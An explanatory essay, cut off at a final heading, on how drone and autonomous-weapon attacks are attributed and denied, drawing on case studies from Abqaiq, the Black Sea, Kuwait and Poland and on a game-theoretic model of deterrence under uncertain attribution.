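# Attribution and Deniability in Drone and Autonomous Weapon Attacks

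## What does it mean to attribute a drone attack?

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack, from the maker of the weapon to the person or state that ordered its use. Deniability is the ability of a responsible party to deny its role without being proved wrong. Drones, meaning uncrewed aircraft or vessels of any kind, make attribution harder and create new opportunities for deniability.

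An invented case helps to show how much the word "attribution" covers. Before dawn a propeller-driven drone crosses the breakwater of a commercial port and explodes against a fuel tank, killing two dockworkers. The manufacturer has sold this model to a dozen governments, and several militias fly it too. A foreign navy's supply ship lies at anchor 300 metres away. By noon the harbour police have an engine, part of a wing and a scorched circuit board. Nobody claims the attack. The government now has at least five things to find out:

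1. Who made the weapon?
2. Where did it take off?
3. Who operated it?
4. Who ordered or sponsored the attack?
5. Did anyone intend the result?

If the engine number leads to a state-owned factory, that identifies the drone's maker, but a dozen governments and several militias could have used it. Even the maker can be unclear when a drone's parts come from several sources. Rogers (2021) recounts in *Future Threats* that in 2019 inspectors examined drones captured from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement that Iran backs. They found military hardware from a state supplier, a fibreglass body that local workshops had built to a state's design, and smuggled commercial parts.

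Suppose next that coastal radar picked up the drone ten kilometres out at sea. It may have come from a ship, and the ship's flag may have no connection to whoever sent the drone. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, cites media reports that unnamed American officials concluded Iran had "resourced and encouraged" an attack on the US garrison at al-Tanf in Syria, but that the drones had not taken off from Iran. An attacker can even launch drones from inside the victim's own country. Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in 2025, and Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack*, asks what would stop China from doing the same to American bases.

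The operator is whoever steered the drone or loaded its route, and this can be a proxy (an armed group that a state supports and that may act for it). The Jerusalem Post notes that a gyroscope in the wreckage may tie a drone of Iranian design to Iran even if local allies ran the ground-control station or did the programming. Sponsorship comes in degrees. A state may sell the weapon, train the crew, pay for the operation, hint at a target or give the order, and saying that a state "encouraged" an attack is a much weaker claim than saying it "ordered" one. Even a signed order would not settle whether the sponsor intended the result, since the drone may have missed its intended target, such as a supply ship, and hit something else.

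Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, had already drawn similar distinctions for computer attacks. His *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin argues that the kind of attribution a government needs depends on what it wants to do. The same is true of the port attack. Officials who want to cut off the supply of engines must identify the maker, and an air force that wants to hit the launch crew must find the launch site. A prosecutor needs a named operator, whereas a foreign ministry weighing sanctions can act if it knows only the sponsor. Investigators may not learn these facts in that order. An intercepted telephone call, for example, might expose the sponsor before anyone knows who flew the drone.

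### Kinds of drone

A person steers a *remotely piloted* drone over a radio link or through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. A *pre-programmed* drone follows a route to coordinates entered before launch, and can do so without any link to its owner. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

People often confuse the last two. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes them by how the target is chosen. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors register something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Even a landmine with no artificial intelligence meets this definition.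 Autonomous navigation doesn't qualify, nor does locking on to a target that a person has already picked, so a drone that flies itself a thousand kilometres to a fixed coordinate is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

Choussat (2026) reports that people still directly pilot most of the small attack drones in the Russia–Ukraine war, leaving at most the final leg of the flight to an AI targeting system. Most documented cases of disputed responsibility also involve remotely piloted or pre-programmed drones. For now, claims about attributing an autonomous weapon's attack are largely inferences from how such weapons work.

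A *drone swarm* consists of many drones that coordinate with one another. Rogers notes that hobbyists can link five to ten drones to a single device, but he prefers to call this a "multi-drone deployment". Ukraine's strike on the Russian air bases used more than 100 drones and still relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Samuel Bendett, a military analyst interviewed by the site, asks whether a supposed swarm can adapt and attack when something on the battlefield changes. The distinction matters for attribution because a hundred separately flown drones require many pilots and radio links, any of which may give the operation away, while a true swarm might need only one person to release it.

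### What changes from a bomber or a missile

Defenders who shoot down a crewed bomber may be able to capture and question its crew. A ballistic missile has no crew, but satellites can detect the heat of its launch, and analysts can use its trajectory to calculate where it came from. Few states own such missiles, so there are few suspects.

A drone gives investigators less to work with on each of these points. It has no pilot to capture. Writing about smugglers in *Rogues with Robots*, Moreland (2025) notes that "drones can't be arrested". A drone can take off from a truck or a ship's deck, fly low and turn several times, so its final heading is poor evidence of where it started. There are also many possible suspects. Rogers counted 102 states operating military drones when he wrote, up from 60 in 2010, not including armed groups. Some of the overlap between suspects' drones is deliberate.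 Iran supplies several groups in one region with models the same as or similar to its own, which makes it harder to verify who carried out a given strike. Good Authority, a political science site, calls the result "drone deniability". Commercial motors, cameras and transmitters also make attribution harder, since tracing a part may lead to a shop with thousands of customers.

All of this applies to remotely piloted and pre-programmed drones today. A pre-programmed drone can also fly without a control link, which removes a signal that might have led to the operator. Autonomy therefore makes the attacker little harder to identify than pre-programming already does. It also removes the person who makes the final choice of target, which matters mainly for the question of intent.

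### "It wasn't us" and "the machine erred"

The familiar kind of denial is about who carried out the attack. A state says it had no part in it, or says nothing. In its work on "unclaimed coercion", IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, observes that without unmistakable evidence, the absence of a claim is enough to create plausible deniability. A denial that few people believe can still be politically useful. In a false flag attack, the attacker goes further and stages the strike so that others blame someone else.

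Autonomy allows a second kind of denial, in which the sponsor admits that the drone was its own but denies that it intended to hit what the drone struck. The sponsor of the port attack could say that it sent the drone to look for warships, that the software mistook a fuel tank for a ship's hull, and that it regrets the deaths.

A claim that a drone attack was an error would be hard to dismiss without investigation, because such errors can happen. In a 2017 collection of papers from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the security analyst Paul Scharre warned that an autonomous weapon that malfunctioned or was hacked might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Weapons of the same type share the same software, so many could fail at once. His warning was a forecast, not a report of an incident. A claim of hacking complicates an investigation more than a claim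 of malfunction, because investigators must also ask who controlled the weapon.

Mistaken attacks are much older than autonomy. Scharre recalls that German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit London, after which Britain bombed Berlin. But an autonomous weapon may leave investigators less to check. A bomber has a crew, and a remotely piloted drone has an operator and perhaps a video recording. If the coordinates recovered from a pre-programmed drone match the fuel tank, the sponsor can hardly blame the guidance, though it could still claim to have picked the wrong building. An autonomous weapon may hold only a target profile, which the tank could fit by chance, so the profile may not show whether the sponsor meant to hit the tank.

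Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, writes in the same UNODA collection that people still set the weapon's task, the type of target, the area, the time frame and the degree of supervision, partly during development and partly at activation. Those settings are probably the best evidence of intent that exists, but the attacker holds the records. If a weapon hits a port after its users confined it to the open sea, it has malfunctioned. A claim of error is much less convincing if they released it over a crowded harbour with a loosely defined target profile. A state that admits ownership but claims error may still be legally responsible for the harm, so the excuse suits a government that would rather look careless than hostile.

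### Judging, saying and proving

"Germany knows who did it" can mean three different things.

An intelligence judgement is an estimate made to inform a decision. It draws on any available evidence, in which Lin includes technical forensics, human sources, intercepted signals, history and geopolitics, and it always carries some uncertainty. A public attribution is a political act in which a government chooses to name someone after considering its allies, the timing and what voters will expect it to do next. Legal proof has to satisfy a court under rules on admissible evidence, and the accused can usually contest it. An estimate of "highly likely" may be enough to justify expelling diplomats but well short of what a conviction requires.

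The case of the bomb-carrying drone at Leipzig/Halle airport in August 2026 shows that assessing who was responsible, publicly accusing a state and identifying a suspect for trial can happen separately. The trade site DroneXL (2026) discussed a US assessment of the case on 27 August, while German federal police declined to comment, citing open investigations. On 1 September two German ministers publicly held Russia responsible. Investigators had found DNA on the device but in mid-August had not matched it to anyone, according to Il Foglio's *The Leipzig drone and Germany’s strategy against hybrid warfare from the air* (2026).

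ComplexDiscovery, another trade publication, reported that the ministers described the kinds of evidence they held but released little of it. Governments have ordinary reasons to withhold evidence. If a government publishes an intercepted message, the other side learns which channel to stop using. Naming an informant may get the informant killed. An ally may have shared some of the material on condition of secrecy, and detectives may want to hold back details for a trial.

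A government with excellent secret evidence and a government with a hunch can issue the same statement, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge an accusation. After two drones carrying explosives failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in 2018, he accused Colombia. Moreland recounts that others blamed dissidents or suspected Maduro's own regime of staging the attack. Official silence is also hard to interpret. An outside study in 2026 judged Russia "highly likely" to be behind the drones that flew over US bases in England in 2024, but TWZ's *Russia “Highly Likely” Behind Drone Incursions Over U.S. Bases In England* (2026) cited no official finding. The British and US governments may not know who was responsible, or may prefer not to say.

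### The untraceable weapon: a warning and a reply

Fear of untraceable weapons predates most of the incidents that now feed it. In *Invisible Threats*, Blum (2012) imagined insect-sized robots that would let individuals harm one another from great distances with little accountability. *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"* (Wittes, 2012) reproduces the essay's opening, in which a robotic spider in a shower checks its victim's DNA, injects an undetectable poison, crawls out under the door and destroys itself while its owner is on holiday in Provence. Blum called such distant, invisible and untraceable devices "perfect weapons".

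An undated essay from the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that also published Blum's, states the worry more carefully. It covers cyberattacks, remotely piloted drones and autonomous weapons together. Precise weapons can be small and have a light footprint at the scene, which spares bystanders but also makes the weapons hard to detect and trace, allowing "essentially unattributable attacks". The essay argues that banning them would not solve the problem, since those most inclined to strike in secret would ignore the ban. It also stresses speed, because a correct attribution that takes months may come too late to matter.

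In the foreword to the UNODA collection, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that autonomous weapons could pose "novel challenges for attribution and accountability" and might appeal to unscrupulous armed groups. She did not explain how autonomy would make an attacker harder to identify, an important omission because a pre-programmed drone can already conceal a lot.

The counterargument is that drones are physical objects that leave evidence behind. *Drone Forensics*, a chapter published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, argues that every phase of a drone operation, from mission planning to delivery, involves documents, communications or activity that investigators can collect. Mobile-phone mast records, for example, may support location data from the drone itself. Kallenborn and Plichta, writing in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI, also describe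 drone forensics as an important emerging method. The Hoover Institution essay concedes, against its own argument, that the drones of its day could hardly avoid detection by even modest air defences. It also said armed drones were unlikely to spread widely or fast, which would have kept the number of suspects small. That forecast was wrong, and the larger number of possible suspects supports the pessimists.

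The two sides are partly answering different questions. A recovered engine is good evidence of who made a drone but weak evidence of who ordered the attack, and detecting an aircraft on radar does not identify its owner. The JAPCC chapter itself lists poor enforcement of drone registration among the greatest obstacles to attribution. But arguments that drone attacks are untraceable tend to assume that nothing goes wrong. Whoever sent the drone into the port could not have known that its engine would survive the fire, and Lin's observation that hackers cannot be fully confident of staying hidden seems to apply to drone attackers too.

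## How do investigators trace a drone attack, and where do they fail?

Real investigators often start with about as little wreckage as the police in the invented port attack, or less if the drone went down at sea. They can't answer all five questions (maker, launch site, operator, sponsor and intent) from a single kind of evidence, so a lot depends on what survives.

### What each kind of evidence can show

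Debris mostly identifies the drone's maker. Investigators compare the airframe with drones captured elsewhere and read the markings on engines and circuit boards. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, uses serial numbers to ask manufacturers who bought the parts. A manufacturer may name a distributor, who may name a customer, and so on until someone has no record of the sale or stops replying.

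Most individual parts are weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) reported in November 2022 that Iranian drones fired by Russia at Ukraine contained components from more than 70 companies in 13 countries and territories. Most of the components were American. An unusual part is better evidence. In February 2020 CAR reported that a gyroscope inside Houthi drones matched gyroscopes from Iranian drones recovered in Iraq and Afghanistan. A drone's shape can mislead investigators about who made it. In 2023 CAR examined wreckage in Kyiv that closely resembled the Iranian Shahed-136 and concluded that Russia was now building its own version.

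Parts can also help date a drone. A Kyiv Independent investigation, summarised in Mediapool.bg's *В руски дронове, атакуващи Украйна, са открити наскоро произведени европейски и американски* (2026), found American and European components made in 2026 inside downed Russian attack drones. A drone cannot have been finished before its newest part was made, so these did not come from an old stockpile. Dating drones this way is useful to officials who enforce sanctions, but it does not identify who launched them.

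The UN Security Council appoints expert panels to monitor sanctions, including the arms embargo on the Houthis in Yemen. Panel members inspect wreckage and send questions to governments, but they depend on the attacked state for access to the debris. Their main job is to find out whether someone broke an embargo, so they often report more about who made and supplied a weapon than about who ordered a particular strike.

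Investigators can learn much more from a drone's memory than from its casing. Flight logs may record where it took off, and a stored route may show where it was meant to go, which bears on intent. INTERPOL's *Framework for Responding to a Drone Incident* (2020), a guide for police, also lists the remote controller, the phone or tablet attached to it, video goggles, memory cards and cloud storage as sources of evidence. Its examples of companion phone apps come from DJI, Parrot and Yuneec, which make consumer drones. An app account for such a drone may lead police to a named person. A military drone has no customer account, and its memory may not survive the explosion.

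Kallenborn and Plichta expect drone forensics to serve national security as well as law enforcement. An army can study wreckage to learn how to stop future drones, even if it never finds out who launched the one it recovered.

Radar and satellites can help investigators find the launch site. A radar track shows a drone's path only from the point of first detection, but investigators can use the drone's range to limit where it could have come from. If a drone can fly 900 kilometres and radar tracked it for the last 200 before it reached its target, its launch site lies within 700 kilometres of the point where the track begins. Satellite photographs may then show launchers or vehicles inside that area.

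Intercepted communications can identify the operator and the sponsor, and sometimes reveal what they intended. They are probably the most valuable evidence, but governments seldom publish them, whereas anyone can reason publicly about motive from the first day. Motive suggests a sponsor, but several parties may share the same one, and false flag attacks are meant to make the wrong party's motive look obvious.

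### Abqaiq and Khurais: a false claim of responsibility

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais. The damage temporarily cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half. The Houthis quickly claimed the attack and said they had used ten drones. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, blamed Iran the same day, and Iran denied it.

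Four days later Saudi officials displayed the wreckage to reporters. They counted 18 drones at Abqaiq and seven cruise missiles, of which four hit Khurais and three fell short of Abqaiq. The Houthis had not mentioned missiles when they first claimed the attack. The Saudi spokesman said the weapons had come from the north, whereas Yemen lies to the south, but he could not yet say exactly where they were launched. On 23 September Britain, France and Germany held Iran responsible, saying there was no other plausible explanation.

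The United Nations took longer and answered narrower questions. In December 2019 the Secretary-General reported that UN staff could not yet independently confirm that the weapons were Iranian. The expert panel on Yemen concluded in January 2020 that the Houthis had not launched the attack, partly because the weapons probably lacked the range to reach the targets from Houthi territory. In June 2020, nine months after the attack, the Secretary-General reported that the missiles and drones, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin.

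The UN identified the maker and ruled out the group that had claimed responsibility, but it did not publicly name a launch site or say who gave the order. American investigators got a little further on the launch site. According to a US assessment that Reuters obtained in December 2019, one drone had passed over a point about 200 kilometres north-west of its target and, given its estimated range of 900 kilometres, had very likely started north of Abqaiq. The assessment also said that nothing recovered from the weapons showed definitively where they had taken off. Iraq also lies to the north, and its government denied that the attack had come from its territory.

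The most direct public evidence about the order to attack is a November 2019 Reuters report, in which unnamed sources said that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had approved the operation. Outsiders cannot check that account, though it fits the physical evidence.

The drones appear to have been pre-programmed. Oil tanks do not move, so coordinates entered before launch would have been enough, and no public evidence suggests that the weapons selected their own targets.

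### The Black Sea: evidence at the bottom of the sea

On 6 October 2026, drones hit two cargo ships, the *Able* and the *Alfa Watan*, in Bulgaria's exclusive economic zone, where the country has rights over resources but limited powers over shipping. Prime Minister Rumen Radev said that day that the drones were either Russian or Ukrainian but that he could not tell which, according to Cross.bg's *Още не мога да кажа от коя страна са дроновете* (2026).

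The *Alfa Watan* sank. Three days after the attack, two paratroopers boarded the *Able*, which was still adrift, and searched for half an hour. Everything had burned and they found no drone parts, as The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian Defence Ministry says no drone debris found on ship attacked* (2026) reported. The defence minister, Dimitar Stoyanov, judged from the damage that an underwater drone had hit the ship, but he refused to say whose. Both Russia and Ukraine had denied involvement, and he pointed out that a Ukrainian drone had hit a tanker, the *Kairos*, earlier.

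His caution had some basis. *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO's doorstep, official says* (Cook, 2026) quotes a NATO official who counted 442 commercial vessels attacked in the Black Sea since January, by Russia and Ukraine together. When both countries are attacking ships, investigators can learn very little from a burnt-out hull about which one was responsible.

On 13 October drones hit two more ships, the *HS Dignity*, which sank, and the *Chelsea-3*. Radev's assessment changed because the *Chelsea-3* had a Ukrainian owner and a partly Ukrainian crew, and sailed under the flag of Malta, an EU member. He told parliament the next day that Ukraine had no reason to attack its own ships and that the attacks benefited Russia. "Logic leads there," he said. "The problem is that we cannot prove it" (translation from The Sofia Globe's *Radev*, 2026).

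The Russian ambassador, Eleonora Mitrofanova, answered this argument from motive by saying that she had no information from her defence ministry and did not rule out "a provocation by a third party". *Bulgaria says Russia likely behind Black Sea strikes as rescue operations continue* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quoted her but wrongly listed the *Chelsea-3* among the sunken ships. The error matters to the investigation because the ship reached the port of Burgas under tow, with breaches in its hull, and may hold physical evidence. On 20 October, the transport minister announced that there was drone debris on board, according to The Sofia Globe's *Drone debris found on Chelsea-3 ship attacked in Bulgaria’s Black Sea EEZ* (2026). He said Bulgarian services would analyse it, or foreign partners if Bulgaria lacked the equipment, and promised to make the results public.

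At Abqaiq, range and direction were enough to rule out Yemen as the launch site. The headline of Cross.bg's *Христо Станев* (2026) quotes the expert Hristo Stanev as saying that no technology can prove where a drone comes from, which is too strong as a general rule. Radev said more narrowly that Bulgaria could not cover its whole economic zone with radar. Sea drones also sit very low in the water, so they are hard to pick out.

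The next attack left better evidence. At noon on 28 October, three sea drones hit the *Contship Jet*, a container ship sailing from Haifa to Constanța, 17 nautical miles east of Cape Kaliakra. A French patrol aircraft had spotted the drones about half an hour earlier and photographed one. Rescuers saved all 18 crew members, and the ship sank around midnight. Radev now expected to have proof, according to Mediapool.bg's *Удареният контейнеровоз край Шабла потъна* (2026).

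Bulgaria's outgoing defence chief, Admiral Emil Eftimov, said on 29 October that the drones had come "from the east" but declined to name a country, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Black Sea being checked for pollution where ship was sunk* (2026). The direction suggests Russia, because Russian-held Crimea lies roughly east of the cape and the Ukrainian port of Odesa lies much further north, but it doesn't establish where the drones were launched, because a boat can change course.

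France published its photograph of the drone on 30 October. Social media users variously called the drone British, Ukrainian and Russian. Беличовска (2026) checked these claims for Factcheck.bg in *Какво се знае за дрона, атакувал контейнеровозa CONTSHIP JET в Черно море*. According to an expert analysis cited there, the drone was probably a variant of the Russian Murena-300S or a boat based on its design. The images showed neither a Russian flag nor the emblem of a Ukrainian service, and there was still no official finding as of 3 November.

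The next day, a week after the attack, the unnamed NATO official told Cook that the drones were Russian-made, judging by design features of their electronics. The official added that a second intelligence source had identified them as Russian with "100 percent certainty", but did not elaborate. Radev still did not confirm that Russia was responsible.

The official's first reason concerns only who made the drone, but in this case that is fairly good evidence of who operated it. Russia has been building up its own sea-drone units, and no armed group is known to operate Russian sea drones in the Black Sea. Ukraine could have captured some and staged the attack, but nobody has produced evidence of that. Russia is therefore much more likely than not to be responsible, though the public evidence would probably not satisfy a court.

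Politics may explain part of Bulgaria's reluctance, since a government that does not want to accuse a country can always ask for more proof. In August the government had taken only two days to call a drone that entered its airspace "most likely" a Ukrainian decoy, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Foreign Minister holds talks with Ukrainian ambassador over drone incident* (2026). That incident happened over land, where wreckage is easier to collect. But Radev's opponents also accused him of being too accommodating towards Moscow, as OBCT's *Bulgaria* (2026) recounts.

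Little is publicly known about how the drones found the ships. The owner of a shipping agency said on television that the attack on the *Contship Jet* had involved artificial intelligence, but The Sofia Globe reported no evidence for the claim. Radev thought the attackers knew very well what they were hitting. That would fit a remote pilot, but it does not rule out software programmed to look for a particular ship.

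### Kuwait: an Iranian drone and an unknown operator

At about 2 p.m. on 26 November 2026, drones attacked military sites in Kuwait, killing two Italian technicians at an air-defence station. The men worked for the Italian subsidiary of Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer. Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran the same day, and Iran denied any involvement, according to CNA's *Two Italians killed in attack on Kuwait site, Iran denies involvement* (2026).

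The accusations differed in whether they named a culprit. Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, told CNN of "several drones of Iranian origin", and The New Indian Express's *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026) quotes a statement that calls them "Iranian-made". Both phrases give the drones' origin without saying who launched them. Kuwait's defence ministry blamed Iran, speaking of "Iranian aggression" in a statement quoted in Naharnet's *Italy says two citizens killed in Iranian drone strike in Kuwait* (2026). Kuwait may have had radar tracks or intercepted messages to support this stronger accusation, but the statements quoted that day cited none.

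An Iranian-made drone may have been launched by someone other than Iran, which has also supplied drones to militias in Iraq, on Kuwait's border. If investigators identified the drone as Iranian by its appearance, they also need to check who made it. Russia builds a version of Iran's Shahed, and in December 2025 the US military announced that it had deployed its own drones modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East.

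Iran's military spokesman, Abolfazl Shekarchi, said that its forces had carried out no operations in the region and suggested a false flag. *Iran Denies Role in Drone Attack on Kuwait Base* (DeCamp, 2026) reports no evidence for that suggestion, but notes that in the preceding weeks Iran had attacked US bases in Kuwait and Bahrain and taken credit for it. Those attacks show that Iran was able and willing to strike Kuwait. They also make the denial a little more credible, because Iran had not hidden its role in them. However, Iran may be less willing to claim responsibility for the deaths of two Italian civilians than for strikes on American bases.

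A radar track would help investigators more than a serial number from the wreckage. Iran lies mostly across the Gulf from Kuwait, so a track over the water would suggest a different launch site than a track that began over the Iraqi desert. No public information indicates whether the drones selected their own targets, and they would not have needed to do so to strike a fixed military site.

### Poland: known drones, disputed intent

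On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian air attack on Ukraine, drones crossed into Poland for about seven hours. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that morning of 19 violations of Polish airspace, a count officials later raised to 21. Polish and allied aircraft shot down at least three of the drones. Tusk blamed Russia within hours. Radar operators had followed drones across the border during the attack, and search teams then collected wreckage across the country. Much of it came from the Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone made largely of foam and often used as a decoy.

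A Russian diplomat in Warsaw said Poland had shown no proof that the drones were Russian, but few governments took that seriously. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland. The head of Belarus's general staff said drones had strayed because of electronic jamming and that Belarus had warned Poland about them. This explanation was better received, and on 11 September Donald Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake". Tusk replied the next day that it was not. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had called Russia's behaviour reckless whether or not it was intentional.

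There was evidence for both an accident and a deliberate incursion. Ukraine routinely jams and misleads the satellite navigation of Russian drones, some of which had strayed into neighbouring countries before, and the Gerberas recovered in Poland carried no explosives. But a state that wanted to test Polish air defences without killing anyone would also send unarmed drones, so the lack of explosives fits both explanations. The number of drones and the distance some of them flew are harder to explain as an accident, since searchers found one in central Poland.

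Even the cause of the damage on the ground needed investigating. Officials at first linked a wrecked roof in the village of Wyryki to the drones. Within a week, the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house, and a Polish minister then said this was likely.

The routes stored in the drones would be the best evidence of intent. A Gerbera normally follows a pre-programmed course, although some carry a camera and a radio link to an operator, and there is no public evidence that any of those in Poland selected targets autonomously. Coordinates inside Poland would make an accident very hard to believe, while coordinates in western Ukraine would support the Belarusian account. Poland did not publish any routes while its allies were arguing about what Russia intended.

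## Does doubt about the attacker weaken deterrence or limit escalation?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. If victims often can't tell whom to punish, attackers can expect less punishment, so doubt ought to make attacks more common. But doubt may also lead a victim to hold its fire, which could limit escalation (a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not). Doubt can have both effects at once, and much depends on what a government does when it is fairly sure, but not certain, who attacked it.

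### A model with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically, with cyberattacks in mind. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it alone knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a "signal", which stands for all the evidence about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. The defender may see an attack where there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure) or blame the wrong party (misidentification).

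The defender combines the signal with what it already believes about each suspect, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It gains from punishing the attacker and loses from punishing an innocent suspect. An attacker strikes if its gain outweighs the extra risk of punishment from striking. Only the extra risk matters, because a suspect may be punished for somebody else's attack even if it does nothing.

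Suppose the defender gains b by punishing a guilty party and loses c by punishing an innocent one. If the suspect is guilty with probability p, retaliation has an expected gain of p × b and an expected loss of (1 − p) × c, so it is worthwhile when p > c/(b + c). Baliga and colleagues use the same rule in different units. A government that fears a mistaken strike four times as much as it values a correct one (c = 4b) must be more than 80% sure of the suspect's guilt. For a milder response such as sanctions, the harm from a mistake may be no greater than the benefit of a correct decision (c = b), and the government need only be more than 50% sure.

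The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from the paper. A drone hits a port, and only two states, A and B, could have sent it. Judging by past behaviour, officials think A is twice as likely as B to be responsible, so the prior odds are 2:1. Investigators then identify the drone's model from the wreckage. A uses that model in 90% of its attacks and B in 60%, so the debris is 1.5 times as likely if A is responsible. The odds rise to 3:1, which is a 75% chance that A did it. A government that requires 80% confidence before it strikes does not strike.

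| Prior odds, A to B | Share of B's attacks using this model | Odds after finding the debris | Chance that A did it | Does striking A pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 60% | 3:1 | 75% | No |
| 2:1 | 5% | 36:1 | 97% | Yes |
| 6:1 | 60% | 9:1 | 90% | Yes |

Investigators recover the same wreckage in every row. If B rarely used that drone model, the wreckage would be almost enough to identify the attacker. Supplying the same model to several armed groups therefore makes it harder to blame any one of them for an attack.

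In the last row, A has been attacking more often, so officials suspect it more from the start. The same debris now leaves a 10% chance that B is responsible, down from 25%. B can therefore attack more safely, and if it does, A will probably take the blame.

### When one attacker emboldens the rest

That last row illustrates the model's main result. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more often too. A defender that concentrates on its worst enemy therefore makes it easier for its other enemies to avoid blame. Baliga gave an example in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). If Americans already suspect Russia, he said, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

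By the same logic, a false flag attacker in the model does best to imitate a rival that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to recognise. American authorities said that Russian military intelligence did something like this when it hacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Iran's Shahed drones are distinctive and Iran has used them openly, so they would be a natural choice for a false flag drone attack.

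In Baliga and colleagues' model, better attribution usually strengthens deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can also identify who carried them out. But two kinds of improvement can weaken deterrence.

Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who launched them. In a numerical example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran at first misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on that evidence, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Attacks that look Israeli are then more likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those as well. Israel goes from using 80% of its opportunities to attack to using all of them, and Saudi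 Arabia goes from 50% to all. Buying a radar that detects many more drone overflights but doesn't help identify who sent them might be a comparable mistake.

Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing the snippet is now certain to be North Korean, but an attack from North Korean servers without it points less strongly to North Korea than before. The United States therefore retaliates less often when the snippet is missing, and in this example North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. An unusual gyroscope could have the same effect on a drone investigation. Once investigators expect to find it, wreckage without one counts slightly in the suspect's favour, even if the gyroscope was lost at sea.

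A defender can deter more attacks by committing itself in advance to a rule for retaliating, for instance through a doctrine that its commanders must follow. Retaliation can't prevent an attack that has already happened, so a government that decides case by case retaliates too little. But the best commitment covers only some signals. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either moderate or strong evidence. With the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, because the commitment prevents many attacks and so moderate evidence is more often a false alarm. By this reasoning, a state would do better to promise retaliation when it has both a Shahed and a radar track leading back to the launch site than to promise it whenever it finds a Shahed.

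These results depend on how the theorists set up the game. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can advertise its power to retaliate but cannot prove it. In some outcomes the advertising deters the attacker, but in another it lures the attacker into striking more, and the defender is still better off.

### How much of this applies to drones?

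The assumption that there are several suspects and the evidence is inconclusive applies well to remotely piloted and pre-programmed drones. It fits the Black Sea particularly well because Russia and Ukraine have both attacked ships there, and each country's attacks make the other's harder to attribute.

The main problem with drone attacks is misidentifying the attacker. Failing to detect the attack matters less, because a drone that blows up a fuel tank gets noticed, whereas the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers. False alarms do happen, as when officials first linked damage to a roof in Poland to Russian drones.

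Drone attacks also tend to come in series, but the model covers only a single attack. In the port example, suppose one state is behind two attacks and investigators find the same model of drone after each. If the two finds are independent, the odds that A is responsible rise from 2:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%, which is just over the threshold. An attacker who relies on doubt may therefore be safer striking once than running a campaign. The second find adds much less if the attacker bought a large batch of the same drone.

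The model fits proxies badly because it assumes that attackers are independent and don't care whether others suffer retaliation. A state and the militia it arms share interests, though, and punishing the militia may do the sponsor little harm.

The most important difference is probably the assumption that a defender who identified the attacker would want to retaliate. Poland blamed Russia within hours in September 2025 and did not strike back. Greene (2026) writes in *Toward Credible Deterrence of Russia's Shadow War* that victims of Russian-linked attacks in Europe have "almost never" responded with decisive retaliation, though he notes that they often attribute the attacks ambiguously. Better forensics will do little for deterrence where a government has decided not to risk war with Russia.

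Weapons that select their own targets would add another difficulty, because every attack in the model is deliberate. Suppose officials are 97% sure that A sent an autonomous weapon but only 70% sure that A meant it to hit the port. The chance that A attacked the port deliberately is then about 68%, below the 80% threshold. A victim could avoid having to establish intent by punishing recklessness just as severely, but it would then be threatening to retaliate for accidents. This argument extrapolates from the model and is not a finding about any known attack.

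### The case for ambiguity

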